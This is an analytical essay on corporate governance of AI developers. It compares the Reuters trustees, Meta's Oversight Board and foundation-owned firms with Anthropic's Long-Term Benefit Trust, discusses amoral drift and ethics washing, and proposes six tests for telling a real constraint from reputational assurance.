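When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners worried that a buyer with political interests might take it over, so they created a single founders share and gave it to a company run by trustees. The trustees guard principles dating from 1941, including that Reuters should "at no time pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction." The share normally has no effect, but if someone the trustees have not approved acquires or tries to acquire 15% or more of the votes, the trustees can cast enough votes to defeat them.

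The trustees have never publicly used that vote. The closest they came was in 2007, when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, was to own about 53% of the combined business, which was far above the limit and hard to reconcile with the principle about a single interest. The trustees approved the deal after Woodbridge agreed to support the principles. Woodbridge now owns about 70% of Thomson Reuters.

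I think the Reuters trustees used their veto to bargain, although waiving their most important rule the one time a serious buyer asked could also be seen as a failure. Because they could have refused, the buyer had to make them a binding promise, and Reuters gained a richer owner at a time when its trustees doubted that it could thrive alone. The share may also have discouraged buyers who knew they would never get approval, but we can't know how many bids it prevented.

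Reuters also has a better way of choosing trustees than the AI companies do. Its nominating committee includes current or former judges of the European Court of Human Rights, who have no reason to care whether the company's managers would enjoy working with a candidate. Anthropic's trustees could also invite outsiders to help nominate new trustees, without changing the trust's powers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

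Meta's Oversight Board decides appeals about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take back the $130 million it contributed in 2019 or the $150 million it added in 2022. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days but does not have to adopt them.

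In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board considered a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta had to follow the order but not the recommendation. It removed the video and declined to suspend the accounts.

By the board's count, Meta had carried out or made progress on roughly three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations it had received from the board by 2025. When the board examined a program that gave celebrities and politicians extra protection from having their posts removed, Meta accepted 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part. These figures are better data than anything available for a trustee board at an AI developer, mainly because both sides publish them. But they include partial changes and work in progress, and they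 count translating a rulebook the same as a change that costs Meta money.

Meta's Oversight Board had no say in the biggest recent decision in its field, Meta's move in January 2025 to end its American fact-checking program and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and without its usual procedure. Axon similarly bypassed its ethics board when it announced plans for a Taser drone.

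### What carries over to AI developers

Some of these lessons apply to AI developers with little adjustment. A mission clause is weak if only the company can enforce it, so an AI developer's guardians need an explicit right to sue and money for lawyers. Rules that protect directors from removal should also cover changes to eligibility, the number of seats and the quorum. OpenAI's arrangement has stronger enforcement than Ben & Jerry's because two attorneys general can go to court. Meta's public replies would also be easy to copy. Anthropic or OpenAI could commit to answering its trustees' recommendations publicly within 60 days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

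The largest difference between these companies and AI developers is how they are funded. Novo Nordisk paid for its growth largely out of its own profits, Meta can fund its board out of a few hours' revenue, and Ben & Jerry's had a rich parent company. None of them had to persuade investors to put in tens of billions of dollars every year before the business could pay for itself. Special shares can preserve a foundation's votes however many new shares the company sells, but they can't make anyone buy the new shares. Investors who may refuse to join the next round, or suppliers who can slow the delivery of chips, have influence that isn't written in any charter. The Danish companies' low debts help their foundations be patient, whereas Anthropic has to pay its cloud suppliers whether or not it releases a model.

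This difference might shrink. Anthropic probably already has enough cash to survive a costly delay. If an AI developer became as profitable as Novo Nordisk, its trustee board would be in roughly the foundation's position, provided the board still had its powers.

The other large difference is that an AI developer's board may need to act faster. The Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months for a ruling on whether they could sue at all. Meta's Oversight Board took four months to decide whether the company had been right to suspend Donald Trump in January 2021. A late decision about an ice cream slogan or a suspended account does limited damage, because the company can still change the slogan or restore the account. Withdrawing a hacking-capable model after four months on sale won't undo the break-ins it was used for, and if the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the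 model at all.

A slow board can still protect the public if a decision cannot go ahead without its approval. Thomson could not exceed the 15% limit while the Reuters trustees deliberated, so the burden of the delay fell on Thomson rather than the trustees. An equivalent rule at an AI developer would block the release of the most dangerous class of models until the trustees approve, and set a deadline for them to give reasons if they refuse. Part-time trustees could do this for one or two models a year, but not for every update.

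## How can a working constraint be told from reputational assurance?

A rule that blocked the most dangerous models until trustees approved them would be a strong formal constraint, but a company could benefit from announcing it even if it expected the trustees never to refuse. Outsiders can judge a trustee board better if they know what the company hoped to get from it.

### Why a company would bind itself

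Some of the people AI developers most want to hire are worried about AI, and a trustee board can help recruiters reassure them. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." TIME reported that he had joined Anthropic by the end of the month. There is no evidence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) attracted him, and OpenAI also had a nonprofit board when he left.

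Companies also want to reassure customers and regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, companies that had built products on OpenAI's models looked for an alternative, and TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described Anthropic as ready to take them on. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that "stability is a key." Regulators may put off writing a law if they think trustees are already watching the managers.

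A board that never acts can reassure both job applicants and customers. They judge it by what they have read about its members and powers, and they rarely find out whether it has used those powers. Using them could make it harder to reassure both groups, because worried researchers want to hear that the trustees might intervene, while customers want to hear that the trustees won't bring the company down. A company with an idle board can tell both groups what they want to hear.

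Holding off investors takes more than reputational assurance. Their lawyers will read the documents, so the power has to exist in law, though its holders don't have to use it. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, a Utah news outlet. The founders' votes keep outside shareholders from taking over, and the founders can use that freedom to give up profit or to pursue it.

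Founders may also want protection from their own later temptations. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders were giving up control of their board to experts who would "help keep them ethical." This is the only motive that requires trustees who will act against the people who set up the board. Anthropic's founders can probably overrule the trust with their employees' help, which would weaken this protection.

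### How profit wears down a mission

Founders might want that protection because of amoral drift, the erosion of a company's mission. Hart and Zingales developed the theory for publicly traded companies, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies it to AI developers.

In the theory, shareholders dislike harm but feel responsible for it only to the extent that their own choice affects the outcome. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by dropping the company's safeguards offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were hers alone. But if there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, she weighs the harm at only 50 cents. She sells, and so do thousands of others who would have preferred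 to keep the safeguards.

Directors who expect a takeover bid and want to stay in control drop the safeguards themselves, which leaves the bidder with less to offer shareholders. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value, so safeguards can be lost even without a bid.

Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, through mission clauses in the charter, shares with extra votes, or boards like those of charitable foundations. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried all three. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in the company's future profits "superstakeholders." Ordinary employees and suppliers prefer a stable company, because a failed risky strategy means layoffs and unpaid bills. A large shareholding gives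 them an investor's appetite for risk, and unlike most investors, they can also withdraw labor or computing power that the company can't do without. At OpenAI, the valuation that set the price of employees' shares nearly tripled in the year to February 2024.

The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from OpenAI's crisis in 2023. The chapter concedes that it can "only speculate" about what happened. The evidence also predates Anthropic's listing. The founders' 50.1% of the votes now rules out the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's theory, but it does not prevent pressure from employees and suppliers. Staff who own shares can now see every day what a delay would cost them, although those who have sold their shares have less to lose.

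### What investors agreed to

Fried and Reiter, the Harvard critics of "mission guardians," worry about the investors who pay for the mission. One reply is that investors accepted these terms knowingly, and anyone who dislikes them can buy shares in another company. OpenAI told investors in its contracts that the nonprofit's mission came first, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the mission may cost shareholders money. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus's 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

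This answers a complaint about fairness well, but it doesn't show that the boards' power will last. An investor who accepted the terms can still refuse to invest more once the mission starts to cost money. Investors bought more than $80 billion of shares in Anthropic's offering, according to NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, but it is unclear what they thought they were accepting. They may have admired the mission or expected it never to cost them much.

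Most critics fear that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because no company can design a bonus that rewards benefiting humanity and they answer only to themselves. In Fried and Reiter's account, Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, and a licensee ended up with the right to sell there forever. OpenAI's directors tried to protect a safety mission, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to treat a board's activity as proof that it works.

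### The charge of ethics washing

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. It cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley that found people at ethics events routinely heard ethics described as a way to stave off government rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for ethics that has become "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint."

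A trustee board can serve mainly as publicity without anybody lying. The company sets up the board, chooses its first members and controls most of what they hear. It gets good publicity and easier hiring at once, and gives up nothing unless the board one day refuses something. The more impressive the board's powers look, the better the publicity, so the ideal board for a company that cares only about profit has sweeping powers and members who never use them, though those members may be honest and work hard. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) similarly argues that ethics work inside companies usually does little good because of the conditions under which people do it. Gad Weiss of New York University, writing for the ECGI, a corporate governance institute, suggests that structures like Anthropic's and OpenAI's may be better understood as "PR instruments." If legislators hold back from regulating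 because of such a board, the public is worse off than if the board did not exist.

A sincere mission can add to the problem because it can justify almost anything. The NDTV column points out that Anthropic defends its rapid progress as a way to get ahead of the "least cautious actors," and compares this to Facebook, which invoked its mission of "connecting people" while finding new ways to keep users scrolling.

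The best answer to the charge is that ethics washing should require little sacrifice, and Anthropic has made choices that required a lot. In his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi discusses, Amodei listed delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively, the dispute with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also cited SB 53, California's AI safety law, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to support. thezvi agreed that these choices involved real sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

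Calvin's own list includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's draft federal bill. The bill best fits the charge of ethics washing. In his view, it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model.

Expensive choices are good evidence about Anthropic's managers but much weaker evidence about its trustees, since nobody has shown that the trustees caused any of them. The better defense of the trust is its right to elect directors, which a purely decorative board would lack and which managers cannot cancel on their own. Future trustees could use that right even if the present ones never do.

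### What scholars would build

Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier wrote a guide for companies that want an ethics board. They divide the design into five choices:

- what the board is responsible for, such as advising directors, overseeing releases or hearing from whistleblowers
- whether it is a separate legal entity or part of the company
- who sits on it, and how they join, leave and get paid
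- how it makes decisions, and whether these bind the company
- what money, information and outside expertise it has

They argue that a separate entity is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but they expect few companies to agree to one. Procedural details can also decide whether a board works. A high voting threshold biases it toward doing nothing, and a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. A board can also make a company less careful, because internal safety teams may rely on the board to catch what they miss.

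Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board of directors. This would deal with a weakness that Fried and Reiter identify in voluntary boards, that competitors without guardians will take the profitable opportunities a guarded company gives up. But a rule for startups would leave out Google and Meta. American corporate law is also mostly state law, so a company might avoid the rule by incorporating in another state. Committee members elected by shareholders or founders would still depend on them. The law might change little at Anthropic, which already has a safety and risk committee.

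Another approach is to change people's financial incentives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying employees in shares, with the number depending on whether safety goals are met, as judged by an outside body like Anthropic's trust. It also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The people who usually profit when a company drifts from its mission would then lose money. But safety is hard to measure, some harms may appear long after employees have received their shares, and few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI developers need.

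Law professors who have commented on Anthropic's prospectus are cautious about how much the company's structure can do. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley said the trust can hold the company accountable only up to a point, according to Head Topics. To explain what public benefit status adds, he said Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept Elon Musk's high price, whereas a public benefit corporation could have had to consider other things too. Kevin Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character, but also told Stokel-Walker that it was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen."

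Roberto Tallarita of Harvard wrote after OpenAI's crisis that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive." He thought that good corporate governance could help for a while but that government would have to take over. He returned to the subject because of the prospectus, discussing with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, what would make a safety commitment last even when it conflicts sharply with profit.

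### Six tests

The trust's own lawyers, Morley and colleagues, called it "a kind of modest experiment," and an experiment needs some result that would count as failure. Outsiders can look for six things to judge whether the trust is a working constraint, though none is proof alone.

| Test | What a pass would suggest | How a company could pass without being constrained |
|---|---|---|
| The board can block a decision | Managers need its agreement | Define its subject so narrowly that expensive decisions fall outside it |
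| It has its own staff and lawyers | It can check what managers tell it | Hire people who hope to work for the company next, and show them only finished reports |
| Outsiders choose its members | Members do not owe their seats to the people they oversee | Draw up the list from which the outsiders choose |
| Members cannot lose their seats over a decision | They can refuse without fear | Appoint only people who are unlikely to refuse |
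| It must publish what it asked for and what happened | Readers can compare its advice with the result | Ask it mostly about small matters, and publish a high rate of agreement |
| Somebody outside can enforce the rules | A breach has consequences even if the board stays silent | Choose an enforcer with too little time or money, and answer its questions slowly |

Blocking power is the most important of these, but a contract that grants it may be weaker than it looks. Schuett and his co-authors note that the worst legal consequence of ignoring a contractual board is liability for breaking the contract. A court can sometimes order a company to comply, but perhaps not before the model goes on sale. If a release would earn billions, managers might choose to break the contract and accept the lawsuit.

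A board's staff and lawyers are easier to check, because the board can publish its headcount and budget without revealing secrets. They matter because managers can deliver information late or bury it in long documents. Schuett and his co-authors advise boards to build relationships with a few trusted employees and compare what different sources tell them. They also warn that a company can use a board's funding as leverage, so they like Meta's practice of paying for its Oversight Board years in advance.

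Under one proposed safeguard, a board member could be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Short terms get around this protection because nobody has to give a reason for not renewing a member's term. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also criticizes the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees on other grounds. Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that these companies do best when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as "virtual owners," and few people would come to feel that way in a year.

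An outside enforcer is useful even when the board has stopped trying to constrain the company. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as a model. That law makes managers of listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting, and many of these companies must have an independent auditor check the result. Similar rules for critical AI safety controls would also cover listed developers that have no trustee board. But it is difficult to find auditors who don't depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding independent AI assessment, so a developer would be helping to pay for the industry that checks it.

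State attorneys general are another possible enforcer. Fried and Reiter cite Tallarita's argument that they are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that an attorney general can act against a large developer, at least after something has gone wrong.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come when public benefit becomes costly, Head Topics reported. For a trustee board, that would be a disagreement with managers over a decision with a great deal of money at stake. Dated minutes from such a dispute would be better evidence than passing any of the six tests.

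The tests also need repeating, because a constraint can change over time. Anthropic's trust would probably have done better on the test of protection from its founders in early 2026 than after the listing in November.
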